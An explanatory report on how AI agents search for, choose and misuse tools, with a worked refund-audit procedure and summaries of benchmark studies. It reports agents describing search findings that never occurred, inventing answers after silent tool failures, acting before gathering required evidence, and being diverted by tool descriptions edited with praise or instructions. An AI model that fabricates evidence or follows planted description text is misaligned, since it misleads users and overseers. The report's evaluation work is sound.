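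The agents answered 557 questions from two public datasets by searching 21 million Wikipedia passages. Each agent faced every question twice, once with the full index and once after the software had removed the passages containing the answer. In the second case, the agent should have admitted that it did not know. Most agents instead gave many wrong answers when they used an ordinary search, which returned its best five passages even when none contained the answer. In a further test, the search replaced those passages with a short message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information.

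| Agent | Admitted not knowing, ordinary search | Admitted not knowing, search that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B | 23% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | under 1% |

For the Qwen models and Haiku, wrong answers fell from 64.5 to 10.5 percent on average. Sonnet and Opus mostly answered from memory, and were right without any supporting passage on 39 percent of the unanswerable questions. They responded better to an instruction in the system prompt, which raised their rate to 17.3 percent. Search-R1, whose developers trained it to search by rewarding only correct answers, kept going. In 72 percent of its wrong runs, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned.

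The wording strongly affected how often Haiku abstained from answering. On one of the two datasets, it abstained in 15.6 percent of cases with the ordinary search and 25.3 percent when the search returned an empty list. The explanation raised the rate to 34.2 percent, and adding a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" raised it to 69.6 percent. With a low-confidence warning above the usual passages, the rate was 17.5 percent, only slightly higher than with the ordinary search.

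These results depend on a search that refuses only when the answer is missing, which was possible because the software had removed the passages itself. Realistic detectors did much worse. With Qwen3-8B, a detector based on BM25 scores refused on only 16 and 37 percent of the unanswerable questions in the two datasets. A language model that checked each passage refused on 61 and 71 percent, but also refused on 28 and 36 percent of the questions whose answers were in the index.

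A tool search would face the same trade-off. If it refuses too often, customers lose refunds that the assistant could have made, and if it hardly ever refuses, the assistant falls back on tools such as `update_order_status`. It is less certain how agents would react to a refusal. A model can answer a history question from memory but can't pay a refund that way, so Sonnet and Opus might take a refusal from a tool search more seriously. They might also use whatever tools they already had. The shop can test this by giving the assistant requests that none of its tools can serve, then comparing how it behaves after an ordinary shortlist and after a refusal.

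## Tracing a failed run to retrieval or to choice

A search test gives a miss rate over hundreds of requests, but it can't explain why one customer got no refund. To explain that, an auditor finds the first step that went wrong in the run's record, then reruns the task with that step corrected to check the diagnosis.

### Seven questions

| Question | Diagnosis if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| 1. Did the catalogue contain a suitable tool? | Gap in the catalogue |
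| 2. Did a search run? | Retrieval miss, because the agent didn't search |
| 3. Did the query express the need? | Retrieval miss, because of the query |
| 4. Did this search or an earlier one surface a suitable tool? | Retrieval miss, because of the search software or index |
| 5. Did the model choose a suitable tool? | Selection error |
| 6. Were the arguments right? | Argument error |
| 7. Did the tool work? | Tool failure |

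The first "no" shows which stage failed. Several equivalent tools may be suitable, so the auditor shouldn't look only for the one in the reference answer. If a suitable tool was on the shortlist before any search, the auditor can go straight to question 5, since a missing search or a poor query did no harm. The auditor must also confirm that the tool was still there when the model chose, because some harnesses drop tools that the model hasn't used for a while.

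If a task has several needs, the auditor asks the questions about each one, starting with the earliest. *SING* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that involved finding the moon phase on the day an author died. The agent searched for moon-phase tools and general knowledge, but never for a tool that could identify the author and the date of death. For that need, the first "no" is at question 3.

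The seven questions don't cover whether the agent acted too early. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested ten combinations of model and harness on 131 tasks that each required one action. In 37 to 67 percent of the cases where agents acted, they had not yet gathered the required evidence. A refund can pass all seven questions even though the agent never checked whether the customer was entitled to it, so the auditor also has to check whether the agent gathered the required evidence before acting.

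A run can also fail after every tool call has gone well, if the agent combines or reports the evidence it gathered wrongly. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) puts the rate of such faulty synthesis at 19.8 percent for GPT-5.5 and 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Reruns that test the diagnosis

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat a diagnosis as a hypothesis to test. They keep everything before the suspected step, edit that step, and let the agents continue from there. If the run now succeeds, that supports the hypothesis, while another failure counts against it if the agents followed the edit. *CausalFlow* (2026) also changes single steps and reruns what follows. The shop's auditor would need simulated tools for this, so that no rerun pays out real money.

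| Rerun | What changes | What a higher success rate suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle run | The auditor puts the right tool on the shortlist | The agent failed because the tool was missing |
| Corrected query | The auditor rewrites the query and keeps the index | The query caused the miss |
| Fewer distractors | The auditor removes similar tools and keeps the right one | The model confused the right tool with another |
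| Changed order | The auditor moves the right tool within the list | A position effect |

In an oracle run, the auditor should replace a search result rather than add a tool, so that the list stays the same length. The auditor also needs a control, as *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (Hwang, Xuan and Kim, 2026) illustrates. The paper compares a memory system's suggestions for an agent's next tool with correct and random suggestions. The table gives average task scores over three runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

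| Condition | Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0.545 | 0.579 | 0.588 |
| Correct tool suggested | 0.682 | 0.643 | 0.666 |
| Random tools suggested | 0.571 | 0.663 | 0.553 |
| Ordinary agent, told not to give up before trying the tools | 0.594 | 0.645 | 0.621 |

With gpt-oss-20b, random suggestions helped as much as correct ones. Hwang and colleagues conclude that much of the memory system's benefit came from agents making more tool calls. For the shop, a suitable control would put an unrelated tool where the oracle run puts `issue_refund`. If the refunds also succeed with the unrelated tool, the missing tool wasn't the explanation.

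A failed oracle run doesn't prove a selection error either. When the agents received the correct suggestion at every turn, choosing the wrong tool accounted for only 4 percent of the remaining failures. In the others, the agent skipped a necessary call, made a call before its prerequisites were met, or used wrong arguments. The auditor should therefore answer questions 5 to 7 for the rerun as well.

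For the corrected query, someone who hasn't read the tool definitions should write the new wording.

Removing distractors also shortens the list, which may help by itself. The auditor can separate the two effects by replacing the similar tools with unrelated ones.

Changing the order of the tools will not fix most selection errors. In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) studied cases from a function-calling benchmark in which models had picked the wrong tool. Moving or duplicating the correct tool's definition corrected at most 23 percent of them. If the model still chooses wrongly after the move, the auditor has evidence against a position effect, but the failure may still be a selection error.

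### Why each rerun needs repeats

Agents behave differently across runs of the same task, even under identical conditions. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, using simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input. On a scale where 1 means that all ten runs called the same tools in the same order, the average similarity was 0.87. Arguments were less consistent, averaging 0.69. Of the pairs of runs that diverged, 60 percent first did so within the first two steps. An auditor should therefore restart from the recorded context just before the suspected step, because a rerun from the beginning may take another route before reaching it.

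*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that results varied between identical runs even with the model's temperature set to zero, which should in theory make its output repeatable.

Suppose the shop's assistant handles a request correctly 40 percent of the time. One successful oracle run would be weak evidence, because an unchanged rerun would also have a 40 percent chance of success. The auditor has to repeat the unchanged run as often as the changed ones. If the unchanged run succeeds in 12 of 20 repeats, the recorded failure may have been bad luck, and the useful finding is that the assistant is unreliable on this request.

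A search normally returns the same ranking for the same query and index, so repeating an identical query gives no new information. The auditor should instead try several wordings, and should run a test more than once if the model also chooses a tool in it.

### A refund that failed because of the query

In another invented case, a customer writes that order 5120 arrived broken and asks the shop to cancel it and return the money. The assistant searches for "cancel a customer's order". The search shortlists its top five results, all order tools, while `issue_refund` ranks 14th. The assistant then sets the order's status to "refunded".

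The catalogue contained `issue_refund` and a search ran, so the answers to the first two questions are "yes". The answer to question 3 is doubtful, because the query mentions cancelling but not the payment. The answer to question 4 is "no", because neither this search nor an earlier one returned a tool that could issue a refund. This is a retrieval miss, but the record isn't enough to tell whether the query or the search software was at fault.

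The auditor restarts the run at the point where the assistant received the search results.

| Rerun | Correct refunds |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 of 20 |
| Unrelated tool in fifth place | 1 of 20 |
| Oracle run, with `issue_refund` in fifth place | 18 of 20 |

In the one unchanged run that succeeded, the assistant searched again and found `issue_refund` itself. With twenty repeats, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the success rate are wide but far apart, at about 1 to 24 percent for the unchanged run and 70 to 97 percent for the oracle run. The assistant would very probably have made the refund if it had seen the right tool.

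To find out why the agent didn't see the tool, the auditor asks colleagues for ten queries that mention giving a customer's money back. Nine of the queries return `issue_refund` in the first five results. The index and ranking can find the tool when the query expresses the need, so the first "no" is at question 3. If `issue_refund` had stayed around 14th place for most wordings, the first "no" would have been at question 4, and the auditor would have examined the tool's definition and the ranking method.

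### The same refund with the tool on the shortlist

Now suppose `issue_refund` ranked third and the assistant still changed the order's status. The first "no" comes at question 5, so the verdict is a selection error. An oracle run would add nothing because the right tool is already there, so the auditor changes the other tools on the shortlist.

| Rerun | Correct refunds |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 of 20 |
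| `issue_refund` moved to first place | 5 of 20 |
| The other three search results replaced by unrelated tools | 4 of 20 |
| `update_order_status` replaced by an unrelated tool | 17 of 20 |

The differences between 3, 4 and 5 successes could easily be chance. The last row shows that the assistant can recognise and use `issue_refund`, and that competition from `update_order_status` accounts for most of the failures. A better query or a longer shortlist wouldn't have helped this customer. The row doesn't show why the assistant chooses `update_order_status`, because removing the tool removes its name, description and parameters together.

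### Failures in SING

Shi and colleagues applied a similar procedure to hundreds of failed runs. Their system, SING, links tools to the goals they serve and searches those links as the task develops. They compared it with MCP-Zero, an earlier system in which the agent also requests tools during the task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 500 MCP-Atlas tasks in three settings: with the right servers provided, with search restricted to the benchmark's own servers, and with a global search over 779 servers and 7,471 tools.

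| Condition | Pass rate | Failed tasks | Retrieval failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right servers provided | 65.2% | 174 | Not applicable |
| SING, restricted search | 49.6% | 252 | 64 |
| SING, global search | 40.2% | 299 | 91 |
| MCP-Zero, restricted search | 45.4% | 273 | 84 |
| MCP-Zero, global search | 34.0% | 329 | 156 |

A language model read each failed run and assigned it to one of four categories, according to the earliest root cause.

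- **Query formulation:** the agent didn't express a need in its queries, as in the moon-phase task.
- **Retrieval:** the query was sound, but the search surfaced no tool that could do the job. In one run, the agent needed data from a Cassandra database, and the search kept returning tools for MongoDB through more than fifteen rewordings.
- **Tool use:** a suitable tool was available, but the agent used it wrongly or chose a distractor instead. One agent called the right tool for listing code changes but gave the wrong repository owner.
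- **Reasoning or other:** the agent had and used the right tools but failed for another reason, such as leaving a required fact out of its answer.

Retrieval caused about 25 percent of SING's failures in the restricted search and 30 percent in the global one. The other three categories together caused the remaining 188 and 208 failures, respectively. The tool-use category includes both selection errors and wrong arguments, so an auditor would have to split it to get a rate of selection errors.

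In the global search, SING had 65 fewer retrieval failures than MCP-Zero but only 30 fewer failures overall, because failures in the other categories rose from 173 to 208. Shi and colleagues explain that better retrieval lets more runs reach the later stages, where they can fail for other reasons. The number of retrieval failures would therefore overstate how many more tasks would succeed with better search.

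An agent can also do worse when given the right servers than when it searches for tools. On MCP-Universe, another benchmark, the agent succeeded on 40.3 percent of tasks with the servers provided and on 45.1 percent with SING's global search. Shi and colleagues suggest that the search produced a more focused set of tools. A server can include many irrelevant tools along with the right one, so an oracle run should supply individual tools where possible.

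### PlanBench-XL and LiveMCPBench

In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that agents often fail after they have seen a useful tool. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, and each task needs at least five different tool calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 51.9 percent.

Here a wrong call is one that produces nothing new that any valid solution needs. For 78.0 percent of the wrong calls in failed runs, the agent had already retrieved a tool that could have moved the task forward. The figure was 71.1 percent when the benchmark disabled some of the needed tools.

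Agents also seemed to favour recent search results, which supplied the tool for 74.1 percent of the wrong calls. This evidence is incomplete, because correct calls may use recent results just as often. Recency also can't be the whole explanation for the wrong calls. When a useful tool was available, the agent had retrieved it more than two searches earlier in 44.7 percent of cases, but within the last two searches in the other 55 percent.

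The benchmark disables a tool by replacing it with one that returns an error, one that returns a wrong value without warning (a silent failure), or one with a related but different function. Silent failures reduced accuracy most for all four models tested. After a silent failure, agents passed the wrong value to a later tool in 42.2 percent of cases, but they never passed on an error message. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) similarly reports that incomplete data led agents to invent answers in up to 38 percent of runs, while outright denials mostly led them to admit failure. For question 7, an auditor therefore has to check the returned value as well as look for an error.

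Retrieval accounted for a much larger share of failures in *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested agents on 95 everyday tasks with 527 tools. People classified half of the failed runs of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as retrieval errors, 13.3 percent as query errors, 18.3 percent as tool errors and 18.3 percent as having other causes. The percentages fit a total of 60 runs, so the share of retrieval errors has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

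Several differences in design could explain the contrast.

| | PlanBench-XL | LiveMCPBench |
|---|---|---|
| Search method | Matches the inputs and outputs the agent asks for | Compares embeddings |
| Results per search | Up to 30, with working tools first | 5 |
| Unit of analysis | Each wrong call in a failed run | One cause per failed run |
| Right tool surfaced but not chosen | Counted | No category |

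The search method probably matters most. No request in PlanBench-XL matches more than 14 working tools, so a search that interprets the request correctly will always include all of them in a list of 30. In LiveMCPBench, a suitable tool can easily fall outside the first five results, for instance when an agent asks to convert a video to MP3 and the tool's description mentions extracting audio tracks. Sonnet 4 had the same success rate with ten results as with five, so a slightly longer list didn't solve the problem.

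In PlanBench-XL, tools also stay available once the agent has retrieved them, so it collects many over a long task. This makes it more likely that at least one useful tool is available before any given mistake.

The same runs can give different results depending on whether an audit counts failed runs or wrong calls. Suppose five runs fail because of retrieval misses, with one wrong call each, and five fail because of selection errors, with nine wrong calls each. Retrieval caused half of the failed runs, but a useful tool was available before 45 of the 50 wrong calls (90 percent).

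LiveMCPBench's categories may also inflate the share of retrieval errors. Its tool-error category covers incorrect calls to the right tool, so annotators have no obvious label for cases where the agent ignored a suitable tool. The shop's embedding search with five results resembles LiveMCPBench more than PlanBench-XL, so the auditor has reason to expect many retrieval misses but still has to count the shop's own failures.

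### When several faults interact

The auditor labels each failed run by its first "no", but a run may need more than one repair. In a third hypothetical refund case, the query misses `issue_refund`, but even if the search had found that tool, `update_order_status` would have distracted the assistant. The auditor therefore tests the retrieval repair and the choice repair separately and together.

| | `update_order_status` stays | `update_order_status` removed |
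|---|---|---|
| Original query | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Corrected query | 3 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The procedure attributes the failures to the query, but correcting only the query fixes almost none of them. If a report named a single root cause, the shop would fix the query, see little improvement, and perhaps conclude that the diagnosis was wrong.

Sometimes, by contrast, any one of several repairs would have been enough. For order 5120, the search would have returned `issue_refund` if the query had mentioned money or if the shortlist had held 14 results, so either change could count as removing the cause.

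Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each fix the same failed run, and they think the idea of a single responsible step is often ill-defined. They also reviewed 29 failed runs in which people had marked the decisive error, and judged the labels uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the agents had tried several approaches, each with its own possible mistakes. Even reruns confirmed or refuted only 30 to 60 percent of Ma and colleagues' hypotheses.

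Language models have the same difficulty assigning causes. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two model judges had an agreement of 0.58 when sorting failures into types, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their agreement was 0.91 when they only had to compare the agent's answer with the true one. An auditor can therefore trust such judges more to tell whether a run failed than to explain why it failed.

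A change of harness can also replace one kind of failure with another. On Lin and colleagues' single-action tasks, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66 percent of runs with one harness and took no action in 1 percent. With another harness, it acted too early in 29 percent and took no action in 37 percent, so the total failure rate hardly changed.

An auditor can test the diagnostic procedure by planting faults. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) does this with agents that search for information. At a known step, it alters a query, a piece of retrieved evidence or the decision to stop, then checks whether diagnostic methods find that step. The shop could hide `issue_refund` from the search in some simulated runs and ask a reviewer to diagnose the runs without knowing which were altered. Runs in which the assistant recovers should stay in the results, because they show which faults it can overcome.

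For each real failure, the auditor should record the first question answered "no", any later faults that a rerun exposes, and every repair that worked. Because one run can have faults at several stages, the counts for the stages may add up to more than the number of failed runs.

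## Testing what sways an agent between tools

Replacing `update_order_status` with an unrelated tool fixed most of the failed refunds but did not show which part of the original tool's definition leads the model to choose it. To find out, an auditor has to change the name, description and parameters one at a time. A controlled test does this over many requests and shows what sways the agent in general, but not why it made one particular choice.

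### How a controlled test works

The simplest test uses equivalent tools, so a difference in what they can do cannot explain a steady preference for one of them. The auditor puts the shop's two lookup tools, `search_order` and `look_up_order`, on the shortlist, sends 100 differently worded requests that need a payment number, and counts the calls to each tool. The auditor then repeats the requests with the tools in the opposite order. Here are some invented results.

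| | `search_order` first | `look_up_order` first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to `search_order` | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Calls to whichever tool came first | 90% | 70% | 80% |

The assistant slightly prefers `search_order` and strongly prefers tools at the top of the list. An auditor who had tried only the first order would have reported a 90 percent preference for `search_order`. With five tools, the auditor rotates the list so that each tool appears in each position once.

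Next, the auditor changes one feature of one tool, such as a parameter name, and repeats the test with the tools in every order. The effect of the change is the difference in that tool's average share of the agent's choices.

Total variation condenses the shares into one number:

```
total variation = 1/2 x (|p1 - 1/K| + |p2 - 1/K| + ... + |pK - 1/K|)
```

K is the number of tools, and p1 to pK are their shares of the choices. If five tools have shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first is 0.4 above the even share of 0.2 and the others are each 0.1 below it. Half the sum of these differences is 0.4, so 40 percent of the choices would have to move to another tool to make the split even. The maximum for five tools is 0.8, when one tool is chosen every time.

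The auditor can calculate the same score for positions in the list. If a model always calls the first of five tools, rotating the list gives each tool a fifth of the calls, so the score is 0 for tools and 0.8 for positions. A model that always calls the same tool scores 0.8 for tools and 0 for positions. To measure the effect of an edit, the auditor can replace 1/K with each tool's share of calls before the edit.

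Small scores mean little, because even random choices are somewhat uneven. A model that made 100 random choices among five tools would score about 0.08 on average.

### When an even split is the wrong baseline

An even split is the right baseline only if the tools are equal in quality, cost and safety. In ToolPrivBench, half the tools in each scenario have more privileges than the task needs, so an agent that spread its calls evenly would have a perfect total variation of zero but use excess permission half the time. In tests by Parkinson and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better with a very uneven split, turning to a higher-privilege tool too early in only 1.5 percent of scenarios.

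Tools that look alike may also differ in what they can handle. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between pairs of tools. In some pairs, one tool had a limit too low for the request, such as a 5 MB file limit when the task needed 300 MB. GPT-5.4-nano picked the inadequate tool in 16 percent of trials when neither description contained praise, and in 51 percent when the inadequate tool's description praised it. A model should never pick the inadequate tool, so an even split would be nearly as bad as the result with praise.

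The same model never picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise. Wang separated the two kinds of limit only after collecting the data, so the difference between them needs to be tested on new data. When the listings gave numeric limits in separate fields and left out the sales text, nano picked the adequate tool 88 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent when the listings were ordinary prose with praise.

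For unequal tools, the auditor compares the number of errors with the edited and unedited versions. The shop could remove the word "refunded" from the description of `update_order_status`, send 100 refund requests, and see how many fewer times the assistant calls that tool by mistake.

An agent's preference between two truly equal tools doesn't harm the customer, but it matters to competing providers who earn money per call. It also matters to an auditor, because a feature that sways the agent between equal tools may also lead it to choose a worse one.

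### Preferences among marketplace tools

Blankenstein and colleagues measured such preferences on tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. They assembled ten groups of five tools that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather, and wrote 100 requests per group that any of the five could handle. Seven models, none newer than 2025, received each request five times, with the list of tools rotated each time. Each model wrote brief reasoning before choosing. The table gives the average total variation over the ten groups.

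| Model | Between tools | Between positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

These scores are out of date, since newer models have replaced all seven. The models relied more on position when no tool in a group stood out, which is still useful to know when designing a test. The scoring also treats the tools in each group as equal. Blankenstein and colleagues checked that the tools did the same job, but not that they were equally fast, accurate or cheap.

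To explain the models' preferences, the study compared seven features of the 50 tools with how often each model chose each tool. Similarity between the request and the tool's description was the best predictor, but a weak one. Together, the seven features explained 14 percent of the variation in how often GPT-4.1 mini chose each tool, and 39 percent for ToolLLaMA.

The researchers then scrambled parts of the tool definitions and measured how far the choices moved from the original shares. For Gemini, scrambling the tool and parameter descriptions together moved 45 percent of the choices. Scrambling only the favourite tool's description moved 42 percent, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved 34 percent. Scrambling names had smaller and less regular effects, and scrambling parameter descriptions alone had the smallest. Results varied widely from group to group,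 so the exact ranking of these effects is uncertain.

Scrambling nearly everything in the tool definitions made the choices less even. A model doesn't choose at random without meaningful text, so an auditor can't get a neutral baseline by blanking out the definitions.

Some preferences may come from training. Blankenstein and colleagues continued training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-identification tool. The tool's share of choices rose from 0.6 to 12.8 percent, still below an even share of 20 percent. Nearly all of the increase came in the first third of the training. A model can therefore favour a tool because of text that is not in its context, and an auditor who reads only the tool definitions would not find the cause.

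### Filtering first, then choosing at random

Blankenstein and colleagues also propose a remedy. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and the candidate tools and lists all those that could do the job. Ordinary software then picks one of these at random, and the main model sees only that tool. With GPT-4.1 mini, total variation fell from 0.338 to 0.108 between tools and from 0.422 to 0.079 between positions.

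In a separate test, each request came with eight candidate tools, two to five of which were suitable. Of the tools the filter kept, 99.6 percent were suitable. The filter kept 88.6 percent of all the suitable tools and returned exactly the right set for 69 percent of requests.

The random draw is fair only between tools that are equally good. If the filter kept both a calendar reader and a tool that can also open emails, the software would pick the riskier one half the time. If the shop's filter wrongly kept `update_order_status` as an option for refunds, about half of refund requests would fail. The method therefore suits a marketplace of interchangeable providers better than a company's own catalogue. A company using it should log the filtered list and the result of the draw, because the main model no longer makes the choice.

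### Changing one field of an MCP tool

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, isolated the fields more carefully. They started from the definitions of 367,174 MCP tools in public registries. After they removed duplicates, 169 tools shared the name `send_email` but had 78 different sets of parameters among them. This raised the question of whether parameters affect which tool a model picks, as well as how it writes the call.

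The study covers five tasks: sending an email, getting the weather, reporting an issue on GitHub, placing an order and creating a pull request (a proposed change to code). For each task, Li and colleagues wrote two versions of the server name, tool name, description and parameter schema. For the names and schema, one version is common in the registries and the other is rarer. One description is brief, and the other also explains the parameters. In each trial, the candidates differed in only one of these fields, apart from a random two-letter suffix on the server name. Five models from 2026 chose among two, three or five candidates for 50 requests per task, and every candidate appeared equally often in every position.

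To separate the effect of a field from that of position, they fitted a conditional logit model, a standard formula for choices among several options:

```
P(choose tool i) = exp(b * x_i + g_i) / sum over all tools j of exp(b * x_j + g_j)
```

Here i is a tool's place in the list, and x_i is 1 if that tool has the common or fuller version of the field and 0 if it has the other. The coefficient b is the effect of the field, and g_i is the effect of being in place i instead of last. The function exp turns each sum into a positive weight, and a tool's probability is its weight divided by the total of all the weights. Features that all the candidates share cancel out.

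Suppose there are two tools, b is 1.5, and the first place is worth 2. A tool with the favoured version has a 97 percent chance of being chosen when it comes first. When it comes second, its weight is exp(1.5), or 4.5, against exp(2), or 7.4, for the other tool, so its chance is 38 percent. The favoured version makes a tool more likely to be chosen, but not by enough to overcome the list order.

The table gives the results for three candidates. An effect counts as clear if its 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero. There are 30 combinations of model and task, because Li and colleagues analysed two kinds of pull-request wording separately. The formula gives no finite estimate for a few of these combinations.

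| Field | Example of the two versions | Clear effects | Favouring the common or fuller version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter schema | `location` or `input` | 23 of 28 | 22 |
| Description | With or without explanations of parameters | 21 of 30 | 21 |
| Server name | `email-server` or `message-server` | 19 of 29 | 17 |
| Tool name | `send_email` or `send_gmail` | 6 of 29 | 6 |

Parameter schemas also had the largest effects. Their clear effects had a median size of 3.82, which means the model is about 46 times as likely to choose a tool with the favoured schema as an otherwise identical tool in the same position. For server names, the median was 1.48, or about 4 times as likely.

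Estimates are missing for Gemini and Qwen in the GitHub issue task because the effect was too strong to estimate. Both models chose a tool with the common schema in every trial, so no finite value of b is large enough to fit the data. When a model always picks the first tool, the estimate for the field comes out near zero or meaningless, because position determines every choice and any effect of the field is hidden. An auditor should look at the raw shares before reading a small coefficient as "no influence".

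### Why `recipient_id` lost

In one test with two email tools, Li and colleagues changed only the name of the parameter for the recipient. A tool that used `recipient_id` instead of `to` got 1 to 10 percent of the choices, depending on the model, while one that used `receiver` got 35 to 51 percent. Since "receiver" never appeared in the requests, a mismatch in wording can't explain the difference. More likely, `recipient_id` suggests an internal identifier, while the request supplied an email address.

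The effect of field descriptions supports this reading. When both tools had the same one-line description for the recipient field, the tool with `to` got 50 to 60 percent of the choices, down from 90 to 99 percent, so the description removed most of the other tool's disadvantage.

Models also tended to favour separate parameters over grouped ones, but this depended on how the request was worded. All five preferred a pull-request tool with separate `owner` and `repo` fields when the request named the two separately. When the request gave them as a single path, the preference weakened for four models and reversed for Qwen. The effect of a fuller description depended on the other tools' descriptions. In the email task, Gemini clearly favoured the tool with a full description when only one of the three had one, but favoured the tool with the brief description when the other two had full ones.

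A misleading name can lead a model to choose a tool that can't do the task. In another test, the customer asked to copy in a second person, and only one of the two tools had a `cc` field. All five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. But when it also used `recipient_id`, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose it in only 53 to 67 percent of trials. In the other trials, they called the tool without the `cc` field.

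Li and colleagues turned off the models' thinking, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, wherever the provider allowed this, and set it to minimal for Gemini. A model that reasons first might work out that `recipient_id` accepts an address. Each trial also ended when the model chose a tool, so no model could learn from a tool's result. A company should repeat the test with the settings its own agent uses.

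### Why the two studies rank the causes differently

Blankenstein and colleagues found that tool descriptions mattered most and parameters least, almost the reverse of the 2026 ranking. The main reason is that the two studies tested different aspects of parameters. Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the parameters' descriptions but kept their names and structure, while Li and colleagues changed the names and structure, which had more influence.

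The other fields also differed between the studies. The marketplace tools had descriptions by different providers, so the models had plenty of text to compare. In the 2026 schema tests, all the candidates had the same brief description, and only the parameters could distinguish them. When Li and colleagues varied all four fields of the email tools at once, the schema still had the largest effect for four of the five models, but the fifth, Qwen, responded most to the description.

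The size of each change also matters. Turning a description into gibberish is a much bigger change than leaving out its explanations. Neither ranking necessarily applies to all models, and an auditor should test the differences that occur among the tools on the agent's shortlists.

### Position effects differ between tests

When nothing distinguishes two tools, most models pick the one listed first. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), Faghih, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of identical tools, and it correctly used the first in 80.2 percent of cases and the second in 13.6 percent. In Wang's preregistered test, both OpenAI models chose the first of two identical tools more often than the second, by about 72 percentage points. In Li and colleagues' order-placing task, all five models picked the first tool in at least 92 percent of trials when the two tools differed only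 in their server or tool names.

But the direction of the effect can change for the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always picked the first tool in those trials, but in exploratory trials by Wang with two neutral listings, it picked the first only 21 percent of the time. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, and either could explain the difference. An auditor therefore has to measure the position effect on the agent's own prompt and can't just subtract a published figure for the model.

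Position matters less when the request gives the model a reason to prefer one tool. GPT-5.4-nano's 72-point position gap shrank to zero when one of the tools covered the wrong region. So if a refund failed even though `issue_refund` was on the list, a strong position effect between equal tools is poor evidence that the list's order caused the failure.

### Edited descriptions

Faghih and colleagues also tested how much a tool's description alone can change a model's choice. They took requests from a function-calling benchmark and offered two copies of the right tool, one with its original description and one with an edited description. They presented each pair in both orders. The edits mostly added praise for the tool, instructions to use it or claims that it was popular, without changing what the tool did.

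*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports in its published version that GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used tools with properly edited descriptions more than ten times as often as the originals. The effects differed by model. In the preprint's tests, naming well-known companies in a description made GPT-4.1 more likely to choose the tool but hardly affected Qwen. With or without the edits, GPT-4.1 used at least one of the tools correctly in about 80 percent of cases, so a success rate would not have shown that most calls had moved to another tool. An attacker could edit a description to divert calls in the same way.

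### Choices that carry over from earlier turns

All these tests start with a fresh conversation, but a deployed agent may already have called several tools. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* (2026) reports that earlier choices lead agents to reuse the same tools, even after other exchanges, and that this can make them pick the wrong tool.

Reuse is often sensible, since a tool that just worked will probably work again. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested what happens when that tool stops working. Four models handled scheduling requests with three groups of tools that looked equally suitable, but only one group worked at any time. The working group changed without notice after turn 15. After turn 40, it stayed the same in some runs and changed in others to a group that had never worked before. The table gives the share of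 tasks the agents completed over the next 25 turns.

| Model | Same tools kept working | Switch to a new group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% |

After the switch, GPT-5.5 kept the task going largely by spreading its calls across the tool groups, and it called tools from all three in about half of the turns. This would be a poor approach with tools that send messages or move money. The other three models more often settled into one routine.

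Ye also added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to change groups after a failure. Without the instruction, GPT-5.5 called no working tool in 18 percent of turns after a switch to a new group, and DeepSeek called none in 36 percent. With it, both figures fell to zero. Gemini improved only from 61 to 52 percent, and MiMo got worse, from 34 to 44 percent. Each condition had only 8 or 16 runs, but the results suggest that an instruction that works for one model may not work for another.

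The shop's auditor can test for carry-over by preparing two conversation histories that end with the same new request and differ only in whether the assistant used `search_order` or `look_up_order` earlier. If the assistant favours whichever tool it used before, the difference between the two sets of choices measures the effect.

### Tool preferences as a fingerprint of the model

Tool preferences differ enough between models to identify which model is running. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these differences to check whether an API is serving the model that its provider advertises. A reseller might substitute a cheaper model, or a compressed copy of the right one, without telling its customers.

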